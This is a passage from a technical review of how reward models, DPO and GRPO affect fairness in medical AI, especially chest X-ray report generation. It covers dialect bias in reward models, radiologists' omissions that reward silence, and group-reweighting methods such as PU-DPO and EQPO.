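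Elle concludes that reward models are too inconsistent to correct the dialect gaps that language models acquire in pretraining. This experiment can't show whether reward models make those gaps worse, because it scored only one answer per question. If the score shifts by the same amount for every answer to a question, the shift cancels out when the answers are compared. A test would therefore need at least two answers per question, one better than the other.

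### Audits of ranking accuracy

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and used rule-based software to translate the prompts and both answers into African American Language. They then checked how often each of 17 reward models scored the better answer higher.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on text translated from mainstream English into African American Language. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, ranging from 1 to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one medical example, a user asks for help interpreting blood test results, and the preferred answer warns that the system isn't designed to give reliable healthcare information. One reward model gave that answer the higher score in mainstream English, but in African American Language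 it gave the higher score to an answer that eagerly offered to review the results.

This kind of error does not cancel out, because it reverses the order of two answers to the same question. The main doubt is whether dialect caused it. Speakers of African American Language rated one translation tool's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the drop may come from odd phrasing rather than dialect. Mire and colleagues also assumed that the better answer remained better after translation.

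Results for average scores were much less stable. All 17 reward models gave the machine-translated text lower scores than the mainstream original. On real posts and speech with human translations, only six scored the mainstream version significantly higher, while nine scored the African American Language version higher. The gap in average scores can reverse depending on the text. Mire and colleagues had no preference pairs written by speakers of the dialect, so nobody knows whether the drop in ranking accuracy would also change on such text.

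Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked mainly at rater groups. Seven reward models scored the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, and Elle compared their preferences with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Overall agreement with people's opinions depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

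Opinions have no correct answer, so this part of the audit does not measure ranking accuracy. A second part comes closer by using BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, a Christian and a Muslim are both seen running from a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Unless the text includes a confession, the correct answer is that it is unknown. A reward model is right if it scores the correct answer highest of the three options. The seven reward models differed greatly in overall accuracy, but all did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. These groups resemble patient groups more than rater groups because they are the people the text is about.

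### What a 15-point gap does to training

Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly in one patient group and 65% in another. Out of 100 pairs in the first group, 80 push the report model towards the better report and 20 push it towards the worse one, a net push of 60. In the second group, the net push is 65 − 35 = 30. In general, at the start of DPO, when all pairs have equal weight, the net push is proportional to

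$$2A_g - 1$$

A 15-point gap in ranking accuracy therefore halves the training signal. The signal also halves in GRPO with two outputs per input. The higher-scoring output always has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so the better report's average advantage is 0.6 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

If each group learned only from its own pairs, short training that improved the first group's reports by 10 points would improve the second group's by about 5, so the gap would widen by about 5 points.

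The effect of longer training depends on the kind of mistake. If the mistakes are random, correct rankings of similar cases outweigh them. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to write either report, the formula behind preference collapse gives the following results.

| | Better-ranked group | Worse-ranked group |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Net push at the start, per 100 pairs | 60 | 30 |
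| Model is right after full training, random mistakes | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Model is right after full training, systematic mistakes | about 80% | about 65% |

The last row assumes that the reward model always misranks the same types of case, such as a particular finding in older patients, and that the report model can distinguish those cases from others. The report model then learns the mistakes, because there are no correct rankings of those cases to offset the wrong ones. An audit that reports only overall ranking accuracy for each group can't show whether the errors follow this pattern. Researchers could test whether the wrong rankings cluster in certain findings or types of image.

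Pooling can also reduce the effect. If the group whose pairs are ranked less accurately supplies 10% of the pairs and the report model can't tell the groups apart, the pooled ranking accuracy is 78.5% and the net push is 57 per 100 pairs for both groups.

In Mire and colleagues' audit, accuracy dropped by an average of 4 points, from 78% to 74%. By the same formula, that weakens the net push by about 14%. Among reward models with above-average accuracy, the largest drop was from 82% to 75%, which weakens the net push by 22%. Drops of this size would probably slow learning for the affected group without reversing it.

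### Are better reward models fairer?

Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the two ranked highest on the RewardBench leaderboard had the smallest difference between fields, measured as a percentage of the average score. The table also shows the share of score variation explained by field, calculated from Song and colleagues' test statistics. For the four reward models in both audits, it includes Mire and colleagues' results.

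| Reward model | Leaderboard rank | Largest gap between fields, % of average score | Variation explained by field | Drop in ranking accuracy on African American Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12% | 16% | – |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 10% | 3% | – |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 8 | 82% | 6% | – |
| FsfairX | 12 | −112% | 9% | 2 points |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 40% | 6% | 4 points |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b | 19 | 263% | 14% | 7 points |
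| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 111% | 11% | 2 points |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87% | 18% | – |

The percentage gap is a poor measure because it depends on the arbitrary constant in the scores. If two groups' average scores are 2 and 1, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score reduces the percentage gap to 9% without changing any rankings. FsfairX has a negative percentage gap because its average score is below zero.

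The share of variation explained by field does not have this problem, and on that measure Nemotron, the top-ranked reward model, is second worst. Among the other seven, those higher on the leaderboard tended to have smaller differences between fields (a rank correlation of 0.93), but including Nemotron lowers the correlation to 0.45. The tendency may be real, with Nemotron as a large exception, but it concerns average scores.

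The tendency does not hold for ranking accuracy. Across Mire and colleagues' 17 reward models, the correlation between accuracy on mainstream English and the size of the drop is 0.16, so the more accurate models lost slightly more, if anything. The most accurate model, with 20 billion parameters, was right on 89% of the mainstream pairs, and a model from the same family with 1.8 billion parameters was right on 83%, but both lost 4 points. In the four shared models, smaller differences between fields did not go with smaller drops either. Eurus had the smallest differences but lost twice as much accuracy as FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

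*The Dialect Tax* tested reward models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and all of them favoured different dialects on different tasks. The paper doesn't compare fairness with overall quality, but it gives no support to the idea that improving a reward model removes its bias. A high overall score is therefore not a substitute for measuring ranking accuracy in each group.

### Audits of medical reward models

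No published audit appears to have measured a medical reward model's ranking accuracy by patient group. The closest study, *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models as judges on 1,026 medical images with questions. For each case, three doctors decided which of two answers was better. OpenAI's o1 agreed with them in 69% of cases, while five models built for medicine agreed in only 51% to 58%. The cases were deliberately hard, and newer models may well do better.

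When ranking accuracy is this close to 50%, small differences in accuracy between groups have large effects. If a judge ranks 58% of pairs correctly in one group and 53% in another, its correct rankings outnumber its errors by 16 per 100 pairs in the first group and by 6 in the second. The first group's training signal is therefore almost three times as strong.

Ding and colleagues report results by organ and hospital department. For o1, accuracy ranged from 59% in ear, nose and throat medicine to 76% in gastroenterology, although some departments had few cases. They do not report results by sex, age or race. If half of the patients were men and half were women, the benchmark could measure a sex gap to within about 6 points, which would be enough to detect a 15-point gap like the one in the example, but not a 4-point gap.

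Demir and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the effect of patient identity, because about half of its prompt pairs came from HealthBench, a collection of health questions. But they did not report results for the health questions separately. They measured how the reward model's scores changed with race and gender, but did not check whether it picked the better response. The prompts also contained no medical images.

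*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) gives results by patient group for a model that writes chest X-ray reports, not for a reward model. The model's scores on RadCliQ, an automatic metric, did not differ significantly in any of 12 comparisons by sex, age and race. This is weak evidence about the metric's accuracy, because average scores could be similar even if the metric missed the same kind of error in every group or scored one group's reports too favorably.

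A direct audit would be fairly simple. Radiologists would look at each X-ray, choose the better of two reports without seeing the reward model's scores, and record the patient's group. Researchers would then compare the model's choices with the radiologists' in each group. If the model chose correctly about 80% of the time in one group and 65% in another, measuring the gap to within 5 percentage points would take roughly 600 pairs per group, and to within 4 points about 930. To separate the effect of the group from differences in disease, the researchers would also need to compare patients with similar findings.

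## What rankings derived from radiology reports reward

In radiology, a program usually ranks the reports in a preference pair by comparing each with the report a radiologist wrote during routine care. Radiologists rarely rank them by looking at the image. Training on the program's rankings rewards a model for agreeing with the radiologist's report, including on what to leave out. If radiologists leave out more for some patients than for others, the model could learn to do the same.

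### What replaces the radiologist

New rankings are slow to collect because a clinician has to read several outputs for every training example. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), three internal medicine physicians picked the best and worst of three AI-written notes, judging correctness, format and readiness for clinical use. The researchers ran two rounds of DPO on these choices, making three passes over the data in each round because they had so little of it. By comparison, Hein and colleagues had 320,000 sampled reports for CheXagent alone. At one minute per report, a radiologist would need more than 5,000 hours to read them.

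Hein and colleagues' automatic judge is one of several substitutes. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses several metrics as judges, and each produces its own preference labels. *RRG-DPO* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) always uses the radiologist's report as the chosen one. For the rejected one, it searches for similar reports and takes the one whose abnormalities conflict most with the patient's. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs by random sampling and reports gains of up to 5% on clinical metrics.

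Even research that starts from radiologists' differing preferences may not use rankings from them. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that some radiologists care more about fluency and others about clinical accuracy. It represents these preferences with reward functions and lets the user set the weight of each.

### What CheXalign's rankings rewarded

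The pairs in CheXalign, Hein and colleagues' pipeline, separated better reports from worse ones. With GREEN as the judge, CheXagent's chosen reports had an average score of 0.63 and its rejected reports 0.26. On the 14 labels that the program CheXbert extracts from a report, such as pneumonia or "no finding", the chosen reports had an average F1 score of 65% and the rejected ones 46%.

After DPO on these pairs, CheXagent's GREEN score on test images rose from 0.249 to 0.325, and its average CheXbert score rose from 47.9% to 51.4%. The CheXbert gain is better evidence of improvement, because GREEN was also used to rank the training pairs. Although BERTScore is a general measure of text similarity, not designed for medicine, ranking the pairs with it instead raised the CheXbert score further, to 53.7%. The gain on GREEN was smaller.

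The rankings also rewarded length. CheXagent's chosen reports were only about 7% longer than the rejected ones, at 56 words against 53. But when the researchers picked the DPO settings with the highest GREEN score, the model's reports grew from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. They then picked the settings with a length-controlled score instead:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{length relative to the reference},\ 1)}$$

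A report twice as long as the radiologist's has its GREEN score halved, while a shorter report gets no bonus. With the new settings, the average length was 69 words. The researchers did not rank the pairs again, so the training data still favoured longer reports. This experiment involved no patient groups, but it shows that a slight tendency in the pairs can become a strong one in the model.

Results for the newer CheXagent-2 suggest that preference fine-tuning can also improve performance on some findings while worsening it on others. Micro F1 pools all the labels before calculating a score, so common findings dominate it. Macro F1 calculates a score for each label and then averages them, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

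| CheXagent-2, F1 in % | Before DPO | GREEN as judge | BERTScore as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro average, 14 labels | 57.8 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Macro average, 14 labels | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 72.0 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| Tubes and other devices | 81.5 | 85.6 | 85.3 |
| Pneumonia | 28.4 | 32.5 | 6.6 |
| Consolidation | 23.5 | 21.4 | 12.7 |
| Fracture | 33.0 | 25.5 | 27.1 |

Both judges raised the micro average by the same amount, but the macro average rose with GREEN and fell with BERTScore. We would expect this if BERTScore's rankings improved scores for common findings and lowered them for rarer ones. The evidence is weak, though, because neither change in the macro average was statistically significant, and the sharp fall in the pneumonia score could by itself account for almost all of the drop with BERTScore. Rarity is not the whole explanation, since the score for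 atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), a common finding, also fell with BERTScore.

These differences are between findings, and Hein and colleagues did not compare patient groups. The differences would affect a gap between groups only if the groups differed in how often they had the findings whose scores fell. For example, fracture scores fell with both judges, which would matter most for groups with many fractures.

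### Style and clinical content

When the radiologist's report is the chosen output, DPO can also learn to distinguish it from the rejected output by style, without learning which is medically right. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* that reference answers are often shorter and more structured than a model's own.

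When the researchers trained on such pairs, the model copied the length of the references and got better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy hardly improved. Pairs written in the model's own style removed this shortcut. CheXalign avoids the difference between human and machine style because the model writes both reports in a pair, but its reports still grew longer.

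In a second experiment, the researchers examined which words DPO rewards. They had three models, each trained with a different preference method, score the same correct chest X-ray reports, and recorded which model had raised the probability of each report's medical words most. The DPO model came first on 14% of the reports, a variant called MMedPO on 27%, and the researchers' own method, FIRE-MPO, on 59%. If the models were equal, each would come first on about 33%. This suggests that DPO concentrates on medical words less than a method designed to do so, but the test only ranks the models against each other, so it doesn't show what share of DPO's reward goes to those words.

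FIRE-MPO changes only the medically wrong phrases in the model's answer, such as "left" for "right", and gives rewards only for those phrases. It also shows the model a copy of the image with the relevant area obscured and reverses the preference, to discourage correct guesses that don't rely on the image. On a set of chest X-ray reports, one model's GREEN score was 80.7 with FIRE-MPO and 71.7 with DPO. The researchers did not compare patient groups, but their result still matters for them. If the answers in each pair differ in style, the model could order nearly every pair correctly in every group, which would hide that its medical accuracy had improved in only some of them.

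### Better metrics, same reports

A better metric might solve some of these problems. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that weights each abnormal finding by its clinical importance. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, one that needs action but is not urgent 0.5, a minor one 0.25, and an expected or harmless one 0. Normal findings add nothing to the score, so a model can't raise it by listing them.

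The researchers compared CRIMSON with eight older metrics in 30 difficult cases where three heart and lung radiologists had agreed on the correct order of the reports. CRIMSON ordered the reports correctly in all 30 cases, GREEN in 10, CheXbert in 8 and BERTScore in 6. The test favours CRIMSON because the same team developed both and designed the test around problems that CRIMSON is meant to solve, such as adjusting for a patient's age.

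On an older dataset, the two best metrics were much closer. Six radiologists counted the serious errors in four sets of 50 reports. CRIMSON's scores matched their counts better than GREEN's on two sets and worse on the other two. In a third test, with 100 pairs of reports, CRIMSON's scores best matched three radiologists' preferences. A developer who replaced GREEN with CRIMSON would probably get somewhat better rankings, but the 30-case test exaggerates the difference.

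CRIMSON also deliberately scores reports differently depending on the patient's age. Calcium in the wall of the aorta counts as harmless at 75 but may need action at 25, so CRIMSON does not penalize a report for leaving it out for the older patient. A model trained on such rankings might mention calcification less often in older people. A test that only counted mentioned findings would then show a wider age gap, even though the radiologists who helped write the rules would approve of the omissions.

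What CRIMSON doesn't change is the standard of comparison. It counts any abnormal finding that is missing from the radiologist's report as false. If the report contains no significant false details, its basic formula is

$$S = \frac{W_{\text{matched}} - W_{\text{false}}}{W_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $W$ is the total weight of the findings in question. Suppose an X-ray shows a consolidation and an enlarged heart, each with a weight of 0.5, but the radiologist mentioned only the consolidation. A model's report that mentions only the consolidation scores 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is perfect. One that correctly mentions both scores (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0, the same as a report that calls the X-ray normal. The more complete report would be the rejected one in a preference pair.

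The comparison with radiologists' preferences could not reveal this problem, because the three radiologists also rated each report's quality relative to the reference report.

### Findings that reports leave out

Radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question, not to list everything in an image. *Real-World Imaging Data* gives the example of a CT scan for lung cancer screening, whose report typically doesn't assess heart disease or osteoporosis even though the scan could be used to assess both. In *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist reviewed 40 random chest X-rays and their reports. The unreported findings included fluid, atelectasis and enlarged hearts. Most unreported findings were common changes of ageing or routine medical devices, but some were clinically relevant.

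Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, call such gaps omission noise. To measure it, they had radiologists look for three findings in a sample of 332 X-rays from CheXpert. Their analysis used two radiologists' answers and counted a finding as present if either thought it definitely or probably was.

They also used a separate set of 500 CheXpert studies that five radiologists had labeled by majority vote. The second column of figures below comes from the counts for that set.

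| Finding | Omitted, two-radiologist audit | Omitted, five-radiologist set |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 16 of 142 (11%) | 20 of 104 (19%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 80 of 153 (52%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (44%) | 102 of 151 (68%) |

The omission rate for enlarged hearts in the first audit is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 61%. The audit also accepted findings that only one radiologist saw, which could have inflated its omission rates. But the five-radiologist set used a stricter rule and had even higher rates, so doubtful findings are unlikely to be the main explanation. In both datasets, fluid was omitted least often and enlarged hearts most often.

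Liu and colleagues noticed the same problem in their results. When a reviewer asked them to look more closely at the images, they replied that some of their model's apparent false alarms might be real findings missing from the radiologists' reports.

### How omissions reward silence

Kobayashi and colleagues create preference pairs by having a language model edit a report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. If the radiologist mentioned the finding, the first version is the chosen one. If not, ordinary DPO treats the finding as absent, and the second version is chosen. So whenever a radiologist leaves out a finding that is visible in the image, the resulting pair trains the model to leave it out too.

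A few pairs that wrongly favour omitting a finding can outweigh many correct ones. Suppose 38 of 64 X-rays show fluid, but the radiologists mentioned it in only 32. The model already prefers mentioning fluid with a probability of 90% on all 38. DPO weights each pair by the probability the model gives to the reverse of that pair's ranking. The 32 correct pairs therefore have a weight of 0.1 each, or 3.2 in total. The six wrong pairs have a weight of 0.9 each, or 5.4 in total, so the net effect of training on these pairs is to make the model less likely to mention fluid.

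The researchers' method, PU-DPO, corrects for this. "PU" stands for positive-unlabeled: a mentioned finding counts as present, while one that is not mentioned counts as unknown instead of absent. For one finding, the loss is

$$R = \alpha R_p^{+} - \alpha R_p^{-} + R_X^{-}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of all X-rays that really show the finding. $R_p^{+}$ is the average loss for preferring the version that mentions the finding, over X-rays whose reports mention it. $R_p^{-}$ is the average loss for preferring the version that omits it, over those same X-rays, and $R_X^{-}$ is that loss averaged over all X-rays.

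The last term wrongly rewards omitting the finding on every X-ray that shows it, whether or not the radiologist mentioned it. The middle term subtracts this error, using the mentioned cases to represent all X-rays that show the finding. In the example with 64 X-rays, the correction raises the push from the 32 mentioned cases from 3.2 to 9.2. Subtracting the 5.4 contributed by the omitted cases leaves 3.8, the same as 38 correct pairs with a weight of 0.1 would give.

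Developers don't normally know $\alpha$, which the correction requires them to estimate, or whether omissions are random, so that the mentioned cases resemble the omitted ones. Kobayashi and colleagues assume random omission only within narrow subtypes, such as small left-sided fluid collections or mild enlargement of the heart. Omission rates can differ between subtypes, but every real case within a subtype must have the same chance of being mentioned.

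### Results by disease

The researchers first tested the method by deleting findings at random from reports known to be correct. When they deleted 30% of the mentions of an enlarged heart, sensitivity fell from 77% with complete reports to 68% for ordinary DPO, and from 80% to 78% for PU-DPO. The pattern for fluid was less regular, with ordinary DPO's sensitivity falling from 75% to 69% when 20% of mentions were deleted, but reaching 73% when 30% were deleted. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of this may be chance.

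With real reports, the researchers trained on seven subtypes of the three findings. They chose subtypes that models often missed, such as small collections of fluid on one side, because a good average for a disease can hide poor detection of its milder forms. The table shows the results for MedGemma on CheXpert, averaged over the three diseases.

| MedGemma, three diseases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
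|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| After SFT on the reports | 65.8% | 87.0% |
| After ordinary DPO on edited pairs | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| After PU-DPO | 84.9% | 83.5% |

SFT did the most damage. It brought the model's wording much closer to the radiologists' but made the model miss more disease, as we would expect if it had copied their omissions. Ordinary DPO did not make the model omit more findings overall. One likely reason is that the researchers filled half of each training batch with cases in which the radiologist had mentioned the finding, compared with the usual 1% to 5% for these subtypes. Pipelines that use the natural proportions may not have this protection.

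PU-DPO detected more disease than ordinary DPO but also produced more false positives. F1 rose from 69.0% to 73.8% for atelectasis, but by only 0.2 points for fluid and for enlarged hearts. These tests used the reports as the reference standard and included only cases where the finding was clearly reported as present or absent.

The five-radiologist set made it possible to test more directly whether the model mentioned findings that the original report had left out. PU-DPO recovered more of the omitted cases of atelectasis than ordinary DPO did, but not more of the omitted enlarged hearts. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that X-rays whose reports mentioned an enlarged heart differed measurably from those whose reports omitted one (p = 0.016), so those omissions were probably not random. They found no such difference for the other two diseases, but a difference would have been hard to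 detect for fluid, which had only 20 omitted cases. The researchers caution that the set is too small to establish consistent improvements.

### If omission rates differ between patient groups

Suppose radiologists leave a finding out of their reports for 10% of the group A patients who have it and 30% of the group B patients who have it. Nobody has shown such a difference, so what follows is an inference from the method.

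Let $p$ be the probability, judging from the image, that a patient has the finding, and let $o$ be the omission rate. The report mentions the finding with probability $(1-o)p$, assuming that radiologists never report it when it is absent. Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs learns to prefer mentioning it only if this is above one half, which means

$$p > \frac{0.5}{1-o}$$

The model learns to mention a finding when its probability is above 0.5/0.9, or 56%, in group A and 0.5/0.7, or 71%, in group B. If an X-ray is 65% likely to show the finding, the model learns to mention it for a patient in group A and leave it out for a patient in group B. The model would still report obvious disease in both groups, so the harm would fall on patients with subtle signs.

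Long training would sharpen the contrast. On an X-ray with $p = 60\%$, the reports mention the finding 54% of the time in group A and 42% in group B. An SFT model that reproduced these frequencies would have a 12-point gap. By the formula behind preference collapse, full training with $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kobayashi and colleagues used, would change these rates to about 97% and 0.1%. Their training lasted only 200 steps, so it would have stopped well short of this. A model that always chose its more likely wording would already have the larger gap after SFT.

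PU-DPO would not remove the difference if developers assumed the same omission rate for everyone. The cases that reports mention would come disproportionately from group A, so the correction would be too strong for group A and too weak for group B. The thresholds below assume that the groups are equally large and the finding is equally common in both.

| Training | Threshold, group A | Threshold, group B |
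|---|---|---|
| Complete reports | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56% | 71% |
| PU-DPO, one correction for both groups | 44% | 57% |
| PU-DPO, a separate correction for each group | 50% | 50% |

With a single correction, the model would detect more disease in both groups, but detecting disease in group B would still take stronger evidence than in group A. Average sensitivity would rise, but much of the gap between the groups would remain.

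All of this requires a model that can tell the groups apart. If it can't, ordinary DPO would apply a threshold of 62.5% to both groups, based on the average omission rate of 20%. Models can recognise race from chest X-rays, so they could in principle learn separate thresholds for racial groups. They could also learn a separate threshold for intensive care patients, whose images usually show tubes and wires.

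### Whether omission rates do differ

None of the studies discussed here measured omission rates by sex, age or race. Kobayashi and colleagues selected X-rays for their audit by age and sex and recorded patients' race, but they published omission rates only by disease. Their audit included 32 enlarged hearts, so a comparison of omission rates between two equal groups would have had a margin of error of about 34 percentage points. The five-radiologist set contains 151, which would reduce the margin to about 15 points for a comparison of men and women if the sexes were equally represented.

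The evidence about care settings is somewhat better. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that radiologists may leave an enlarged heart out of an intensive-care report when the doctor asked only about the position of a tube. Reporting habits also vary between hospitals, at least for spine MRI. *Prevalence and Reporting Rates of Extraspinal Findings* found that radiologists at a hospital in Ghana had reported 63% of the findings outside the spine, while most earlier studies elsewhere found rates between 7% and 47%. These figures are for incidental findings on MRI and do not apply to chest X-rays, but they make it plausible that omission depends on where a patient receives care. If patient groups differ in how often they are in intensive care or which hospitals they attend, their omission rates could differ even if every radiologist treats all patients alike.

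Age could matter too, since many of the omissions in the review of 40 X-rays were age-related changes. But older patients have more of these changes, so this doesn't show that radiologists omit a larger share of them in older patients. Many of those omissions are also harmless.

Similar report scores across patient groups, like those in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, can't establish whether preference fine-tuning widens or narrows performance gaps. If radiologists left more findings out of reports for one group and the model learned to do the same, its reports would still match theirs and score well.

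## Reinforcement learning on medical images and the gaps it leaves

The work on EQPO, a variant of GRPO designed to narrow gaps, comes closest to a direct test on patients. Its developers first posted it in October 2025 as FairGRPO. They trained medical models with ordinary GRPO and with EQPO, and tracked the gaps by age and sex during training.

The main runs used a correctness reward, with no judge to rank the answers, so they can't show what happens when a judge ranks one group's outputs less accurately than another's. The way GRPO turns rewards into updates does apply to preference fine-tuning, because it is the same whether the rewards come from an answer key or a reward model.

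### Seven datasets and three models

The developers combined seven public datasets that cover five types of imaging.

| Dataset | Type of image | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 212,243 | 225 |
| ISIC-2020 | Skin | 26,501 | 6,625 |
| VinDr-Mammo | Mammogram | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 8,012 | 2,003 |
| Hemorrhage | Head CT | 1,986 | 515 |
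| PAD-UFES-20 | Skin | 1,839 | 459 |
| COVID-BLUES | Lung ultrasound | 266 | 96 |

CheXpert supplied about 80% of the training examples, but every dataset has the same weight in the overall results. COVID-BLUES has only 362 recordings from 63 patients, and its 96 test recordings count as much as the 6,625 test images in ISIC-2020.

The base models were MedGemma-4B, the medical model QoQ-Med3-8B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model gave ten answers per image, and the developers switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They divided patients by sex and into four age bands: 18 to 25, 26 to 50, 51 to 75, and over 75. Their main measure was the gap between groups in F1, a score that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

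### Images that give no signal

Since GRPO learns nothing from an image on which every answer is wrong, training could leave behind a patient group that has many such images. But GRPO also learns nothing when every answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that an input provides no signal:

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

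Here $p$ is the model's chance of answering that input correctly and $G$ is the number of answers. With five answers, the chance of some signal is 94% when $p$ is 50%, and 23% when $p$ is 5% or 95%. With ten answers, as in the EQPO runs, it is almost 100% when $p$ is 50%, and 40% when $p$ is 5% or 95%.

Bay and Yearick also prove that, when $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the size of the update is

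$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

multiplied by the contrast between the model's right and wrong answers. The first factor is largest when the answers split evenly. The next table applies both formulas to an invented minority that supplies 10% of the images, with five answers per image. It assumes that the contrast is equally strong in both groups and that all images within a group are equally hard.

| Starting accuracy, majority | Starting accuracy, minority | Chance of a signal, majority | Chance of a signal, minority | Minority's share of the total update |
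|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 23% | 94% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 94% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 23% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 94% | 23% | 2% |

GRPO gets more training signal per image from the group whose accuracy is closer to 50%. If the model is right more than half the time in both groups, that is the group with lower accuracy, so GRPO tends to narrow the gap. If the model is right less than half the time in both, it is the group with higher accuracy, so GRPO tends to widen the gap.

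DPO behaves differently on hard cases, because a pair that the model orders wrongly keeps a large weight.

A group's average accuracy isn't enough to predict the effect. An average of 50% could mean that the model answers every image correctly half the time, which gives a strong training signal, or that it is always right on half the images and always wrong on the rest, which gives none. Similarly, a model that rarely reports a disease is nearly always right about patients without it and nearly always wrong about those who have it, so it may get little signal from either.

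Developers could check this before training by sampling many answers per image and counting the images without a signal in each patient group. Bay and Yearick did a similar count for 215,608 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers per problem from a language model. With eight answers per problem, 44% of the problems would have given no signal. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7%. Jeddi and colleagues compared one attempt with 16 on medical images, and the same comparison within each patient group would show where reinforcement learning has a signal to learn from.

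Developers have some choice over which model reinforcement learning starts from. For its GRPO stage on CheXpert, *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) started from a fine-tuned version of MedGemma with a good average F1 across findings and a balance between common and rare ones. Choosing the starting model by its performance across patient groups could change how much training signal each group gets.

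### Ways to get more out of hard images

Sampling more answers helps when accuracy is very low or very high. At 5% accuracy, the chance of a signal rises from 23% with five answers to 96% with 64. *DAPO* (2025) instead discards inputs on which the answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of inputs with mixed answers. This makes training more efficient, but the discarded inputs contributed nothing anyway, so a patient group with few informative images would still have a small share of the batch.

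In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, raised average accuracy on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, compared with 88% for a version without the division. The simulated model learned each problem separately, so the result shows the formula's effect on hard inputs but doesn't show how a real model learns from images.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that performance was lower at checkpoints where the model failed to produce any right answers on more problems (a correlation of −0.86). This is consistent with such problems hindering training, but weaker models also fail on more problems, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

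The training signal from a hard image isn't always useful either. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a right answer reached by chance gets a large weight when the model's other answers are wrong. This is a particular concern for yes-or-no diagnoses, where a model that can't read the image may still guess correctly. Over many images, rewarding lucky guesses would mostly teach the model which answer is more common.

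### How EQPO reweights patients

EQPO is based on a different explanation for why GRPO might widen gaps. Ordinary GRPO treats every image alike, so a large group contributes more to the update. If accuracy starts out equal across groups and each group's accuracy improves mainly through training on its own images, the largest group improves fastest. As with DPO, the second assumption fails when the signs of disease look the same across groups, because training on one group's images then improves accuracy for the others too.

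EQPO divides each advantage by

$$T_g = \sqrt{N_g}\;\bar r_g$$

where $N_g$ is the number of images from group $g$ and $\bar r_g$ is that group's mean reward, which here is its accuracy. Suppose a batch has 400 images from group A, with 80% accuracy, and 100 from group B, with 50%. Then $T_A = 20 \times 0.8 = 16$ and $T_B = 10 \times 0.5 = 5$. Each image from group B counts 3.2 times as much as one from group A, which raises group B's share of the total weight from 20% to 44%. EQPO applies the same scaling to whole datasets, then rescales the batch.

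The developers illustrate the effect with a majority 100 times as large as the minority. If the model is equally accurate on both groups, the minority gets 1/101 (about 1%) of the "optimization budget" under ordinary GRPO and 1/11 (about 9%) under EQPO, which gives the developers' figure of 9.2 times as much. This figure follows from the formula and is not a measured improvement in accuracy.

EQPO's reweighting can't help with images that give no signal, because their advantages are zero and dividing them by a small number leaves them at zero. It can only amplify what the model learns from a group's other images.

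When nobody has recorded age or sex, EQPO groups images by clustering them on the rewards of the model's answers. In HAM10000, the developers matched one cluster to an older minority. Its average scaling factor was 2.1, compared with 0.001 for the majority cluster. Group size can't explain a difference that large. The factor depends on the square root of group size, so even a group 8,000 times bigger would account for only about a 90-fold difference. Most of the difference must come from the mean rewards, so the minority cluster probably contains images that the model almost always gets wrong. It may include many older patients because their images are harder to diagnose.

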